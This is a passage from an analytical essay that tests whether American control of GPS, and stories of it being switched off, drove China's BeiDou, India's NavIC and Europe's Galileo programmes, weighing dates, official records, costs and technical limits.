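The claim that Washington gave up too little is also difficult to refute. Any military that can jam radio signals can deny GPS somewhere, whatever the United States promises. Sharing control of GPS would have tested the claim. The Academy's panel had recommended giving foreign countries a voice in GPS policy, but Washington turned down Europe's request for a more substantial role. Chip customers would be in much the same position if a supplier removed a remote disabling function but kept sole control over the software updates its chips need.

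A third explanation, from Lewis, is that the switch was never the main cause. Lewis concluded that trying to forestall foreign satellite programmes "does not work" because Europe, Japan, China and India all wanted space capabilities of their own, for national pride and to avoid an American monopoly. European officials had written in a space strategy that Europe should not depend on outside infrastructure, and France's president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo it would become an American "vassal". The European Commission also had a commercial motive. In *Galileo*, the proposal that launched the programme, it put the potential world market at €40 billion by 2005 and feared that European firms could not compete for it without equal access to the technology.

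Lewis was writing in Washington when many Americans suspected that Galileo was a trade scheme or an attempt to gain some control over American military activity, and the paper shows some of that impatience. It also reports that Galileo's promoters said their main purpose was to end reliance on a foreign, military-run system that its owner could shut off at will. So control of the switch was part of the public case for Galileo. Chirac's remark is also about dependence, but dependence in general rather than any particular way of degrading a signal. Lewis doubted that even a larger share in running GPS would have satisfied Europe.

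There is therefore strong evidence that selective availability was not the cause of Galileo, but only weak evidence on whether American control of GPS was a cause, because Washington never gave up that control. The Academy's forecast has held up best, since it allowed that concerns about sovereignty could produce a rival even if the signal was free. RAND's has held up less well, because rivals appeared even though the United States went on providing GPS without charge, at a cost of about half a billion dollars a year in 2000. One of those rivals came from China, which Pace and colleagues had not counted among the powers able to build a full system.

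The National Research Council's forecast may have been right about some potential rivals to GPS that were never built. In 1995 the Academy's panel listed Inmarsat, the international maritime satellite organisation, as a possible competitor, and RAND thought Japan was capable of competing. Inmarsat never launched a rival constellation, and Japan began with satellites that supplemented GPS. If ending the error did deter them, evidence would be hard to find, because abandoned plans leave little trace. But RAND's economic argument explains their restraint at least as well, because the GPS signal was free both before and after the error ended.

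## China's BeiDou: the lost-missile account and the dates

China launched its first two navigation satellites in October and December 2000, within months of the American decision to stop adding deliberate error to GPS signals. The usual explanation for the launches begins in March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate the island's voters. According to this account, the first of three missiles hit its target, but the other two went astray because the United States had altered or cut off the GPS signals that guided them. The Chinese army then resolved never to depend on GPS again and built its own system, BeiDou.

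The RNT Foundation's *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*, a 2023 speech from an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, gives this account and says the humiliation "birthed a 24-year effort". If that is right, BeiDou is the clearest example of an off-switch leading a state to build a rival system.

### Where the missile story comes from

The story seems to have become public in 2009, 13 years after the event, when Chan quoted an unnamed retired senior officer in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a South China Morning Post report. The officer said that the first shot had hit its target and that, while everyone was applauding, "we lost track of the second and the third". Chan wrote that no senior officer had said this before, although Chinese officers had often warned that Washington could deny them GPS.

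Chan blames the crisis on a proposal by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, to conduct relations with Beijing on a "state-to-state" basis, but Lee made that proposal in 1999, after the crisis. The same mistake, the three missiles and the applause all appear in *96年我2枚导弹发射失败 GPS疑被美军做手脚*, which Huanqiu, the website of the state-run Global Times, published around New Year 2013. The article therefore probably repeats the same account and does not independently confirm it. It names nobody who was there, and in one sentence it calls American tampering certain and an interruption of GPS a possible cause.

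Newspaper reports from March 1996 differ from the later story, in which all three missiles fly towards Keelung, in the north of Taiwan, and two land far from where China aimed them. On the first morning of the tests Poole, a correspondent in Beijing, reported a statement from Taiwan's defence ministry that two missiles had landed inside target zones, one near the southern port of Kaohsiung and one near Keelung. The Independent then reported a third missile, and the ministry said that all three had come down inside the zones China had announced. A week into the tests, the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan Port Shrugs Off Missiles Falling Nearby* reported four missiles, three off Kaohsiung.

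Taiwan's ministry had a reason to reassure the public, and a missile can land inside a large zone and still miss its aim point. But the tests improved the reputation of Chinese missiles. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *China's Missile 'Tests' Reveal A Potential US Can't Ignore*, Asian defence experts now thought the missiles could land within 500 yards of a target, though Western analysts had doubts.

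The missiles were M-9s, which the Chinese army calls DF-15s, and they probably did not use GPS. A Federation of American Scientists page written after 1999 still described GPS guidance for this missile as a suggestion for the future. Huanqiu reports that China put civilian GPS receivers into some missiles after the Gulf War, but does not say which ones.

The United States also had no obvious way to deny the GPS signal in one region, as the story requires. Selective availability worked only worldwide, and the Pentagon did not finish proving that it could deny the signal by region until early 2000. American forces could have jammed receivers within range of their ships and aircraft, but neither Chan nor Huanqiu offers evidence that they did.

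Something may still have gone wrong. "Lost track" could refer to the army's own tracking equipment, or the officer could have been remembering an earlier round of tests in July 1995. The evidence for interference is weak, but Chinese officers may have sincerely believed that the Americans were responsible, and even a false belief can lead a state to start a programme.

### The ship that stopped

Chinese accounts often add an earlier incident, from July 1993, when the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Ports in the region turned the ship away under American pressure, and it spent 24 days in international waters before Saudi and American inspectors found no such cargo. Huanqiu also says that the United States shut off GPS in that part of the Indian Ocean, and that the ship stopped because the crew no longer knew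 which way to go.

That addition is hard to believe as told. A GPS satellite orbits about 20,200 kilometres up, or some 26,600 kilometres from the centre of the Earth. The share of the Earth's surface from which it is above the horizon is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{6{,}371}{26{,}571}\right)\approx 0.38$$

Switching off the satellites over the *Yinhe* would have disrupted navigation across more than a third of the planet. A jammer on a nearby American warship could have blocked the signal locally. But a container ship that loses GPS still has a compass, charts and radar, so it doesn't need to stop. The *Yinhe* had a simpler reason to wait, which was that no port would take it. GPS was also still incomplete in 1993, so the crew could have lost the signal for a time without anyone interfering.

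The *Yinhe* incident at least happened early enough to have been a cause of BeiDou. Shi, in *中国为什么要建立北斗卫星导航系统?* ("Why did China build BeiDou?"), says that news of it led the satellite engineer Sun Jiadong and Shen Rongjun, a deputy head of the defence science commission, to write to the leadership proposing a Chinese system. The government approved one in December 1994. However, Xinmin Weekly (2020), a Shanghai magazine, says the Gulf War prompted the same letter, and that China had an overall design for the satellites early in 1993, months before the United States accused the ship. Both accounts are late retellings, and Xinmin Weekly gives the general who received the letter a post that did not exist until 1998. If its dates are right, the *Yinhe* incident could have helped a finished proposal win approval but could not have prompted it.

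### A programme older than its supposed causes

Chinese engineers started a navigation satellite project around 1970, before the United States began GPS in 1973. China ended it in 1980. In 1983 Chen Fangyun, an electronics scientist, proposed a cheaper method that needed only two satellites. According to Beijing Review's *Your Place in the World* (2009), a team checked the theory by calculation in 1984, the state approved a two-satellite project in 1986, and researchers demonstrated it in 1989. Selective availability began in March 1990.

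| Date | Chinese programme | Events that people cite as causes |
|---|---|---|
| About 1970–1980 | First navigation satellite project | |
| 1983 | Chen proposes two satellites | |
| 1986 | State approves a two-satellite project | |
| 1989 | First demonstration | |
| 1990–91 | | Selective availability begins; Gulf War |
| Early 1993 | Overall satellite design | |
| July 1993 | | *Yinhe* |
| 1994 | Government approves BeiDou | |
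| March 1996 | | Missile tests |
| 1999 | Study of a second generation begins | |
| Late 2000 | First two launches | |
| 2004 | Construction of the second generation begins | |
| 2009 | Work on the global system begins | |
| 2012 | Regional service | |
| 2020 | Global service | |

The missile tests of 1996 cannot have caused China to approve BeiDou or to start coordinating its radio frequencies with other countries, because both happened earlier. Beijing Review dates the approval to January 1994 and Shi to December 1994, more than a year before the tests in either case. The frequency coordination also began in 1994, according to *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* by Ran, an official of the China Satellite Navigation Office.

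The 1991 Gulf War is much more likely to have influenced BeiDou's approval, since it came between the demonstration and the approval. Xinmin Weekly says the American use of GPS in that war showed Sun and Shen that a Chinese-owned system was crucial to national security and the armed forces. The United States kept selective availability off during the fighting, so Chinese planners saw the value of satellite navigation, and any lesson about denial was their own inference.

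The argument in Beijing continued after the war. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) describes leaders in the 1980s and 1990s who saw no point in paying for something that GPS already provided free. Money was short, and human spaceflight had priority. BeiDou could move to building prototypes only after officials diverted funds from other programmes. Its powerful sponsors included Chen and Qian Xuesen, one of China's most influential scientists, who told top leaders that the country needed its own satellite navigation. Experts therefore feared dependence early on, but for years this fear was not enough to secure more funding.

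### Whether 1996 changed the programme

An incident can speed up a programme that already exists. If the loss of two missiles had shaken the Chinese army, the effect should have shown up in BeiDou's design, because the system China had approved was useless for guiding such missiles.

Unlike a GPS receiver, which only receives signals, a terminal for the first BeiDou system also had to transmit them, as Forden (2004) explains in *The Military Capabilities and Implications of China's Indigenous Satellite-Based Navigation System*.

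1. Two satellites over the equator broadcast a signal that carries the time.
2. The user's terminal picks up part of it and sends it back to the satellites, which relay it to a control centre on the ground.
3. The centre works out the user's distance from each satellite from the travel times.
4. The centre guesses the user's altitude, calculates a position, looks up the altitude of that place on a digital map and repeats the calculation with the better figure.
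5. It sends the position to the user.

If the satellites are at **s**₁ and **s**₂, the measured distances are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the Earth's radius is *R* and the altitude is *h*, the centre solves

$$|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{s}_1|=d_1,\qquad |\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{s}_2|=d_2,\qquad |\mathbf{x}|=R+h$$

for the position **x**. The map takes the place of a third satellite. The fourth that GPS needs, to correct the receiver's clock, is unnecessary because the centre does all the timing. The equations have two solutions, one on each side of the equator, but that hardly matters to a country that lies entirely in the north.

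The design was economical, and Pollpeter and colleagues give its accuracy as 20 metres. But a terminal that transmits can reveal its position, and the system reportedly failed for users moving faster than about 0.28 kilometres a second. According to FAS, an M-9 missile ends its flight at over Mach 6, or roughly 2 kilometres a second. Forden allows for up to six trips of 36,000 kilometres between ground and satellite for each position, which would take 0.72 seconds. The missile would travel about 1.4 kilometres in that time.

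China nevertheless launched this system in 2000, on the principle Chen had proposed in 1983. Forden did find a possible military use. After the launch of a third satellite in 2003, a user with an atomic clock could fix a position by receiving signals without transmitting any, accurately enough to help intercontinental missiles that carry several nuclear warheads but not accurately enough for most conventional weapons.

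Technical problems and limited funding could also explain the timing of the launches. BeiDou used the body of a Chinese communications satellite, the DFH-3. The first DFH-3 leaked fuel and failed to reach its position in November 1994, and the next did not succeed until May 1997. Xinmin Weekly describes the first BeiDou as a way to test the idea for little money, and quotes its chief satellite designer as saying that a global network would have taken too much time and funding. Year-by-year budgets would show whether spending jumped after 1996. Pollpeter and colleagues list what delayed the programme and what advanced it, but mention neither the missiles nor the *Yinhe*.

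BeiDou's second generation is more likely than the first to have been a response to the events of 1996. It works like GPS, so users can find their position without transmitting. Ran dates the first study of it to 1999. A three-year delay between a shock and a new design is plausible, but 1999 was also the year American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs. Construction did not begin until 2004, when China could afford it. Pollpeter and colleagues say that by then leaders wanted to end reliance on GPS and also hoped satellite navigation would create new industries.

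The crisis may have helped BeiDou even if no one interfered with GPS. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, and The National Interest's *The Third Taiwan Strait Crisis* argues that this humiliation, together with the Gulf War, persuaded Beijing to spend heavily on modernising its forces. Huanqiu itself says that China could not track the carriers. A larger military budget and a new interest in hitting ships at sea would have favoured BeiDou.

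### A share in Galileo

In 2003 China also agreed to join Europe's Galileo system and pledged €200 million. Europe was looking for partners and money, and China stood to gain contracts, technology and a second source of signals that Washington did not control. Adding a second supplier was Hirschman's remedy for dependence.

Europe would not give China, its partner in Galileo, access to the system's encrypted government service or a real say in its security. When the private financing collapsed in 2007, the EU paid for the satellites itself and kept the main contracts for European firms. Chinese officials felt they were being treated as customers, though they had paid to be partners.

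The dates only partly support the idea that this disappointment produced the global BeiDou. China started building its second-generation system in 2004, the year after it joined Galileo and well before the partnership soured. It seems to have wanted both a share in Galileo and its own system. Europe's decisions may have hastened the global system, on which work began in 2009, but the plan to cover the region first and the globe later was older. Beijing Review's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* (2016), which prints an official white paper, presents the three stages as steps in one strategy and mentions no quarrel.

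China and Europe then competed for radio spectrum. BeiDou's planned signals overlapped the band Europe wanted for its encrypted service, which gave Europe the same jamming problem that Galileo's original frequencies had threatened to give the United States.

### What independence cost and how long it took

Pollpeter and colleagues estimated that expanding BeiDou to a global system of 35 satellites would cost about $8 billion, similar to what other countries were spending. Chinese officials planned to spend 60 billion yuan by 2020. To recover that money, Chinese receivers would have needed 70 per cent of the home market.

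China began offering a regional service 18 years after the project's approval in 1994, and a global one after 26 years. Pollpeter and colleagues count from 1986, which puts the global service at 34 years. GPS took 22 years from its start in 1973. China saved little time by going second, even though the Americans had already shown that satellite navigation worked.

For most of this time Chinese users kept relying on GPS, which still had 95 per cent of the Chinese receiver market in 2010. BeiDou could serve 800,000 users but had only 120,000 in 2012, and Chinese receivers cost several times as much as GPS ones. Even border patrols that carried BeiDou sets seem to have used GPS when they needed a precise position. Huanqiu reports that China's precision weapons generally carried receivers for both GPS and the Russian GLONASS, an inexpensive safeguard in case either supplier cut off access.

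The new system also used some foreign parts. The first second-generation satellite, launched in 2007, reportedly carried only Chinese atomic clocks and had timing trouble. Later satellites used Chinese clocks with Swiss ones as backups.

BeiDou has since caught up. In 2023 a US government advisory board judged GPS "substantially inferior" to it, according to Payload's *GPS Faces Growing Competition from China's BeiDou*. GPS World's *New BeiDou white paper touts system's successes* records the launch of the 59th and 60th satellites in September 2024. Seibo's *China's Satellite Navigation Industry Reaches $79.9 Billion in 2024* (2025) reports that by the end of that year 288 million phones could use BeiDou and China's satellite navigation industry had an output of 575.8 billion yuan ($79.9 billion). Both reports draw on figures from a semi-official industry association. China expects to launch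 the next generation by 2035, according to Jennings in *China's next-gen BeiDou satellite system to ramp up rivalry with US-based GPS*.

### The case for the switch, and the case against it

The argument that the switch caused BeiDou is still good without either incident. China's main military worry is a war over Taiwan in which the United States might intervene. No country would let an enemy use its satellites to target its own ships, so Chinese commanders had to assume they would lose GPS when they needed it most. If they could have counted on GPS, its free signal would have met much of their need. On this view, BeiDou's military value comes largely from escaping American control, and fear of a cut-off and the wish for accurate missiles are not separate motives. Chen and Qian argued for independence without any incident to prompt them, as theory predicts far-sighted planners would, and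 Chinese officers have openly said that Washington could deny them GPS.

The documents only modestly support this argument. The letter from Sun and Shen would be the best evidence, but Xinmin Weekly's summary of it stresses the importance of a Chinese-owned system and does not mention a cut-off. The official histories in Beijing Review and Ran's account do not mention an American switch, although a story of foreign bullying would have suited them. Officials may have left it out for diplomatic reasons, since Ran was addressing a joint workshop with Americans.

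The timing of China's spending is also evidence against the switch as the motive. Leaders gave the programme little money while selective availability caused a 100-metre error. China spent its large sums after the error ended in May 2000, and it began the global system two years after Washington decided to stop buying satellites that could produce the error. China most likely spent more because it had become richer. Regional denial may have replaced the error and frightened Beijing more, but in that case selective availability itself explains very little.

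Every civilian user of GPS received the same degraded signal, and most countries did nothing about it. Unlike them, China thought it might have to fight the United States, and it had rockets, a satellite industry and, eventually, the money to build its own system. It also had a habit of self-reliance that was unrelated to GPS. Before approving BeiDou, it had built its own communications satellites, after an argument in the 1980s in which one camp wanted to buy foreign technology.

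The evidence therefore suggests that China built BeiDou partly because the United States owned GPS and the two countries might go to war, and that the two famous incidents played at most a supporting role. A different American policy on the deliberate error in GPS signals would probably not have stopped China, because no promise could have convinced the Chinese army that GPS would keep working during a war with the United States.

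## India's NavIC: the Kargil account and an unfinished system

In May 1999 Indian soldiers discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-controlled Kashmir and occupied about 130 mountain outposts above the town of Kargil. India recaptured most of them in a 74-day war. According to the common account, India asked the United States for GPS help during the fighting, Washington refused, and India therefore built its own navigation satellites, now called NavIC.

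The dates fit the Kargil account better than they fit the Chinese one. India approved NavIC seven years after Kargil, whereas China approved BeiDou before the missile tests that supposedly inspired it. The Kargil account's weakness is that the people who describe the refusal disagree about what Washington refused.

### Three versions of the refusal

In one version, the United States cut off or degraded the GPS signal over the battlefield. Business Today's *Only three satellites left active* (2026) describes foreign navigation access as "restricted over the combat region". Goswami, Mahato and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Standalone NavIC for the Indian Missile Program*, write that GPS "was denied in the conflicting region" and call this the primary reason for the project.

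The objection to the Chinese missile story applies here too, since in 1999 selective availability worked only worldwide and the Pentagon was still testing regional denial. Switching off the satellites above Kashmir would have disrupted GPS over Serbia, which American forces were bombing during the first weeks of the Kargil fighting. Jamming would have needed a transmitter in the line of sight of the receivers. Kargil is more than 1,000 kilometres from the sea, which rules out American ships, and neither Business Today nor Goswami and colleagues mentions a jammer.

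Another possibility is that India asked for the encrypted military signal and the United States refused. This would fit some vague reports, such as a news agency story in ThePrint, an Indian news site, that the United States "refused to share GPS data". Washington could have refused, since it decided who got the keys. But the refusal would have been closer to a sales ban than to an off-switch, because India would have lost nothing it already had. It would be evidence about off-switches only to the extent that it taught India to fear one.

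In the third version, India wanted the locations of Pakistani soldiers. ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India's answer to GPS* reports that Washington turned down a request for "GPS data for enemy locations". GPS has no such data, because its receivers never report where they are. India could have sensibly asked for satellite photographs of the mountains, and the United States could have refused, but the remedy for that would be an imaging satellite rather than a navigation system. A.S. Kiran Kumar, a former head of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), which built NavIC, showed the same confusion when he told ThePrint that the system would help in identifying enemy locations.

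### What the pilots used

The Indian air campaign offers the best evidence about the signal. Lambeth (2012), in *Airpower at 18,000’*, drew on interviews with Indian air force leaders. Air Marshal Vinod Patney, who commanded the campaign, said that only one squadron had GPS when the war began, so the air force bought hand-held receivers on the open market and fitted them into its aircraft. The method was simple:

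1. The pilot received the coordinates of the target.
2. The receiver gave the aircraft's position on the approach.
3. At a distance worked out in advance, the pilot released the bomb.

This let MiG-23 and MiG-27 pilots bomb in level flight, out of reach of shoulder-fired missiles, instead of diving at the target as they had before. MiG-21 pilots used GPS receivers and stopwatches to bomb supply routes at night. The Pakistani air force's director of operations also described India's GPS-assisted bombing.

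Receivers bought on the market would have had the deliberate error of up to about 100 metres, like all civilian receivers. A pilot flying at 900 kilometres an hour would have missed by as much by releasing a bomb 0.4 seconds late. Unguided bombs also tended to overshoot in the thin mountain air. Patney called the arrangement "somewhat ad hoc" but expected reasonable results if the coordinates were accurate.

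The pilots' experience rules out a lasting cut-off of the civilian signal over the battlefield, but not a short interruption or a refusal of the encrypted signal. A refusal would have left Indian forces trying to hit small bunkers with the civilian signal, which the Americans had deliberately made less accurate. That might explain why Indian officers remember Washington denying them GPS. This is a guess, but it doesn't assume secret jamming or that anyone lied.

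Lambeth notes that the last Pakistani troops left under diplomatic pressure from the United States, which does not suggest American hostility to India either. This is only weak evidence against the account, since Washington could have refused a request in May and still helped India in July.

### Where the account comes from

In January 2016, Lele (2016), a retired air force officer at India's main defence studies institute, was asked whether the United States had denied India GPS and replied that open sources contained no official information about it, only a few media references. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* (2016) cites two such references, one in the Times of India in April 2014, almost 15 years after the war, and one in the Deccan Chronicle the day after India launched the seventh NavIC satellite. Earlier reports may exist, but the timing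 resembles that of the Chinese missile story, which also became public long after the event.

Goswami and colleagues provide the strongest support for the Kargil account. One of them works at the missile range of India's defence research agency, which also publishes the journal, and people there may know things that the public does not. But their paper is about NavIC's accuracy, and they mention the denial in two sentences of the introduction, without saying who asked for what, when, or who refused.

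People in the Indian defence establishment evidently believe the account now, but that belief could have started the programme only if officials held it when they made the decision. The relevant evidence is therefore what Indian officials wrote in 2006, rather than what they have said since the satellites went up.

### When India decided, and what it said

Lele dates the start of ISRO's work to about 2010, 11 years after the war, but official records show that it began earlier. In August 2006 a minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, that the government had approved the system that May. The written answer, *Indian Regional Navigational Satellite System* (2006), says that the system would have seven satellites, cost 14.2 billion rupees and take six to seven years, and that ISRO had already begun buying critical components. *Department of Space* (2018), a report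 by India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), gives the same approval date and cost, and records that ISRO had identified receivers as a critical technology by October 2004. Lele may have been thinking of the construction of the satellites, the first of which was launched in July 2013.

By 2006 the deliberate error had been gone for six years, so India cannot have built NavIC to escape it. Fear of a complete cut-off in wartime remains a possible motive. The minister's answer described the purpose as navigation and timing over the Indian subcontinent, and did not mention Kargil, the United States or any denial. ISRO officials came closer to naming a motive when they met Indian companies in July 2006. According to *India To Build Independent Satellite Navigation System* (2006), they stressed that the whole system would be under Indian control and that Indian firms would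 build the receivers.

That expresses a wish for independence but does not mention any particular refusal. The minister may have been tactful, since New Delhi was negotiating a civil nuclear agreement with Washington at the time. But the minister was answering a member of parliament's question about an expensive new programme, and a story of betrayal in a recent war would have helped justify it.

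India responded much faster to an undisputed failure in the Kargil war, when local shepherds noticed the Pakistani troops before the Indian army or air force did. In October 2001, little more than two years after the war, India launched a satellite that could photograph the ground at a resolution of one metre. Its first navigation satellite came 14 years after the war. India already had experience with imaging satellites, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the difference is large.

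NavIC also has a military use that does not depend on American intentions. Goswami and colleagues calculated that for some periods each day no GPS satellite is high in the sky over large parts of India and the surrounding seas. Obstacles may then block signals from the remaining satellites to a cruise missile flying 5 to 10 metres above the surface. India's satellites stay over the region, at about 36,000 kilometres, so some are always well placed. In the earlier illustrative sum, this adds to *V*, the value a home-built system has even if the supplier is completely trustworthy.

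### What the programme produced

The system should have been working by December 2011. CAG found that it was still not operational in June 2017, even though all seven satellites had been in orbit for more than a year. Of the 45 contracts the auditors examined, 36 were unfinished at the original deadline and seven were still unfinished in May 2017. Because ground stations were late, satellites with a life of 10 to 12 years sat idle for between 14 months and four years. ISRO bought eight modems that could not work with four of the seven satellites, and later had to buy eight others. CAG attributed some of the delays to events outside ISRO's control, but a substantial part to poor follow-up, poor coordination and "sheer administrative laxity".

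The handling of receivers is particularly hard to reconcile with an urgent military need. An army cannot use a navigation system without receivers, yet ISRO opened its programme to develop them only in March 2017 and told the auditors that receivers were the users' responsibility.

A shortage of money does not explain the delay. By March 2017 ISRO had spent 12.8 billion rupees on the programme, less than the government had approved, and another 11.6 billion on launches and maintenance. The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026) converts the total to about $375–380 million, or roughly $35 million a year since approval. The total is about a twentieth of the estimated cost of China's global system, but India wanted to cover only its own territory and about 1,500 kilometres beyond it.

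ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) reports that NavIC's first seven satellites carried Swiss atomic clocks of a type that also failed on Europe's Galileo satellites. In 2016 ISRO admitted that the clocks on the first satellite had stopped working. Without an accurate clock, a satellite can still relay messages, but a receiver cannot use its signal to work out how far away it is. Four of the 11 satellites India had launched by 2025 were in use only for broadcasting messages.

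Replacements arrived slowly, when they arrived at all.

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| System in service | December 2011 | Not operational in June 2017; in service by 2018 |
| Replacement for the first satellite | August 2017 | Heat shield failed to open and the satellite was lost |
| NVS-02 | January 2025 | Engine did not fire; satellite stuck in the wrong orbit |
| NVS-03 | End of 2025 | Launched on 30 October 2026 |
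| NVS-04 and NVS-05 | At six-month intervals after NVS-03 | Still in preparation in July 2026 |

According to The Space Review, a command never reached a valve on NVS-02, which stayed shut and kept oxidiser from the engine that should have raised the satellite into its final orbit.

On 13 March 2026 the clock on another satellite, IRNSS-1F, stopped. That left three working satellites, IRNSS-1B, IRNSS-1I and NVS-01, but a receiver needs four to find its position. In July Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible for space, told parliament that NavIC could no longer provide a position on its own but could still provide the time. A receiver that already knows its position needs only one satellite to correct its clock.

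Whether India lacked the capacity or the will to finish NavIC is disputed. Like China, it lacked good atomic clocks and had to learn to make them. But India builds its own rockets and has sent spacecraft to the Moon and Mars. The Space Review suggests that these prestigious missions drew attention away from navigation. Ashwin Prasad, a space analyst quoted by ThePrint, says the problem is that ISRO does all the work. He wants private companies to build parts of the system because the technology is now mature.

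Both explanations count against the simple account. If India lacked the capacity, then a strong motive was not enough, even for a state with a mature space programme. If it had the capacity but used it elsewhere, then it feared an American cut-off less than the Kargil story implies. The missing receivers suggest weak will, and the failed clocks suggest weak capacity. The Swiss clocks also show that a state can own and control a system but still depend on foreign suppliers for its most important parts.

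### What Indian forces use instead

Indian forces mostly use other countries' satellites for navigation. Goswami and colleagues write that GPS has been the main system in almost all kinds of Indian defence equipment. India considered Russia's GLONASS as an alternative, but Russia let it run down in the early 2000s. Lele told ThePrint in 2026 that India's military, including its modern combat aircraft, relied on GPS and GLONASS.

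In July 2026 the government told parliament that users faced no security problem, because the armed forces have receivers that combine NavIC with GPS, Galileo and GLONASS. The Week's *Is NavIC setback a concern for India’s national security and defence preparedness?* (2026) agrees that the forces could still operate, but warns that India had less independent capability for precision-guided weapons and for linking its units.

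So India's present protection against an American cut-off comes mainly from having several foreign suppliers, which was Hirschman's original remedy. Washington cannot switch off Russian or European satellites. But having several suppliers does little for equipment that receives only GPS, and it would protect India less if an enemy jammed the frequencies that all these systems use. NavIC also broadcasts in the higher S band, which Goswami and colleagues consider harder to jam because most commercial jammers do not cover it.

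Pakistan faced the same blurred GPS signal in 1999 and chose a different supplier. China provides it with BeiDou's military signal, according to The Space Review, which also says that the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan exposed NavIC's limitations.

The design itself works when enough satellites do. In June and July 2021 Goswami and colleagues recorded positions at four sites on India's missile test range, once a second for 24 hours, while six satellites were operating. They measured the horizontal scatter of the readings with the formula

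$$2\text{DRMS}=2\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

where the two σ terms are the standard deviations in the east–west and north–south directions. The scatter was 1.5 to 1.8 metres for GPS and 4.2 to 4.4 metres for NavIC on its main frequency. Most of the difference comes from geometry. A receiver's position error is roughly its error in measuring distances multiplied by a factor that depends on how widely the satellites are spread across the sky. For horizontal position, that factor was about 0.9 to 1.0 for GPS and 2.0 to 2.4 for NavIC. Using both systems together cut the scatter to as little as 1.1 metres, so NavIC was worth having even while GPS was available.

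NavIC regained its independent position service on 3 December 2026, when ISRO put NVS-03 into operation, according to IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026). The new satellite carries an Indian atomic clock and clocks that ISRO bought. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, called four satellites the minimum, according to Webindia123's *ISRO places NVS-03 satellite in orbit, restores NavIC to minimum operational configuration* (2026). He said that full service needs the entire constellation, according to The New Indian Express' *NVS-03 to strengthen navigation, but entire constellation best for full service* (2026).

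A simple calculation shows how fragile the minimum is. Suppose each satellite has a 90 per cent chance of working through the next year, independently of the others. The chance that all four do so is

$$0.9^4\approx 0.66$$

With seven satellites, the chance that at least four survive is over 99 per cent. The real odds were worse, because the first seven shared the same type of clock and so tended to fail for the same reason. The real odds with four may also be worse, because one of them, IRNSS-1B, has been in orbit since 2014 and has reached the end of the 10 to 12 years that CAG gave as the life of a navigation satellite.

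## Europe's Galileo and a comparison of all the programmes

Europe debated Galileo in public, and its main ally, the United States, controlled GPS. The European Commission published its reasons for the programme before ministers had agreed to anything, national governments argued over the cost, and the press soon reported American objections. The evidence about motives is therefore much better for Galileo than for BeiDou or NavIC, where much of it comes from later accounts.

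*The Politics of Galileo* (Lembke, 2001) traces the idea for Galileo to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel. In 1991 the organisation proposed replacing ground beacons with satellites, and wanted a system under civilian control by about 2010. European transport ministers backed a European contribution in 1994. Airlines wanted a prompt warning when a satellite sends bad data, which GPS lacked. *GPS versus Galileo* (Beidleman, 2006), a study by a US Air Force officer, lists some unintended GPS failures, including one in 2000 when faulty satellites left parts of Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska without a navigation signal for 18 minutes.

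### What Washington offered

In February 1999 the European Commission gave three reasons for not relying on other countries' satellite navigation systems. Europe would not control services on which lives depended, a foreign monopoly might one day charge high fees, and European firms would struggle to compete for the equipment market. The first concern includes the risk that a foreign state could switch the service off. The second is also about foreign leverage, but no change to the satellites could remove that leverage.

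American and European officials met three times in 1998. The Europeans wanted firm guarantees against disruption, a full part in designing and running the system, shared control, and equal opportunities for their industry. The Americans refused to share control, but said that if Europe accepted GPS as the world standard for civilian use, they would consider issuing a statement of intent to keep the signal free, end selective availability and give notice before withdrawing the signal.

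This was the closest the United States came to giving up the switch to keep Europe as a GPS customer. The offer was weak, because it was only to consider a statement of intent, and Clinton had already said in 1996 that the deliberate error would end. Still, a government that mainly feared the switch would probably have bargained for a firmer guarantee. The Commission instead recommended building Galileo, and warned that if Europe waited, the market would adopt GPS as its standard and leave Europe with a supporting role. Japan had already joined the United States in recognising GPS as a global standard. The Commission may also have thought that a guarantee would be worth little without shared control.

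The European Commission used the end of selective availability in May 2000 as an argument for Galileo. In November it wrote that the Americans had removed the error overnight, under pressure from users and because of Galileo. It argued that European receiver makers and their customers should not have to adapt without warning to decisions made elsewhere. The Commission was complaining that Europe had no say in a product on which its firms depended, rather than about a cut-off, since the signal had just become about ten times more accurate.

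That December, a briefing for British MPs by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology also described the end of the error as at least partly a response to Galileo. This gives some support to Lewis, who said the same in 2004 without citing a document. But neither the Commission nor the briefing offered evidence from inside the White House, and the Commission had an interest in making its project look influential.

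### The governments that had to pay

European governments disagreed about the purpose of Galileo. According to Lembke, France, Italy and Spain saw it as a strategic public service, and France did not want a detailed cost analysis to delay the programme. Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden wanted private investors to commit early, and opposed military use because it might deter them.

The economic case for Galileo did not count protection against a cut-off by Washington. Lembke reports industry estimates of €74 billion in benefits between 2001 and 2020, against €7 billion for building and running the system. In the terms of the earlier illustrative sum, *V*, the value of a system apart from protection, was more than ten times *C*, its cost. On those figures, Europe should have built Galileo even with no chance of a cut-off.

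The estimates were too generous. About €56 billion of the benefits would go to users, many of whom could have got them free from GPS. The Commission also expected the European market for satellite navigation to grow from €935 million in 1999 to €8.4 billion in 2005, with €6 billion of that from mobile phones, which contributed nothing at the time. Still, the figures show which arguments the promoters expected to persuade finance ministries.

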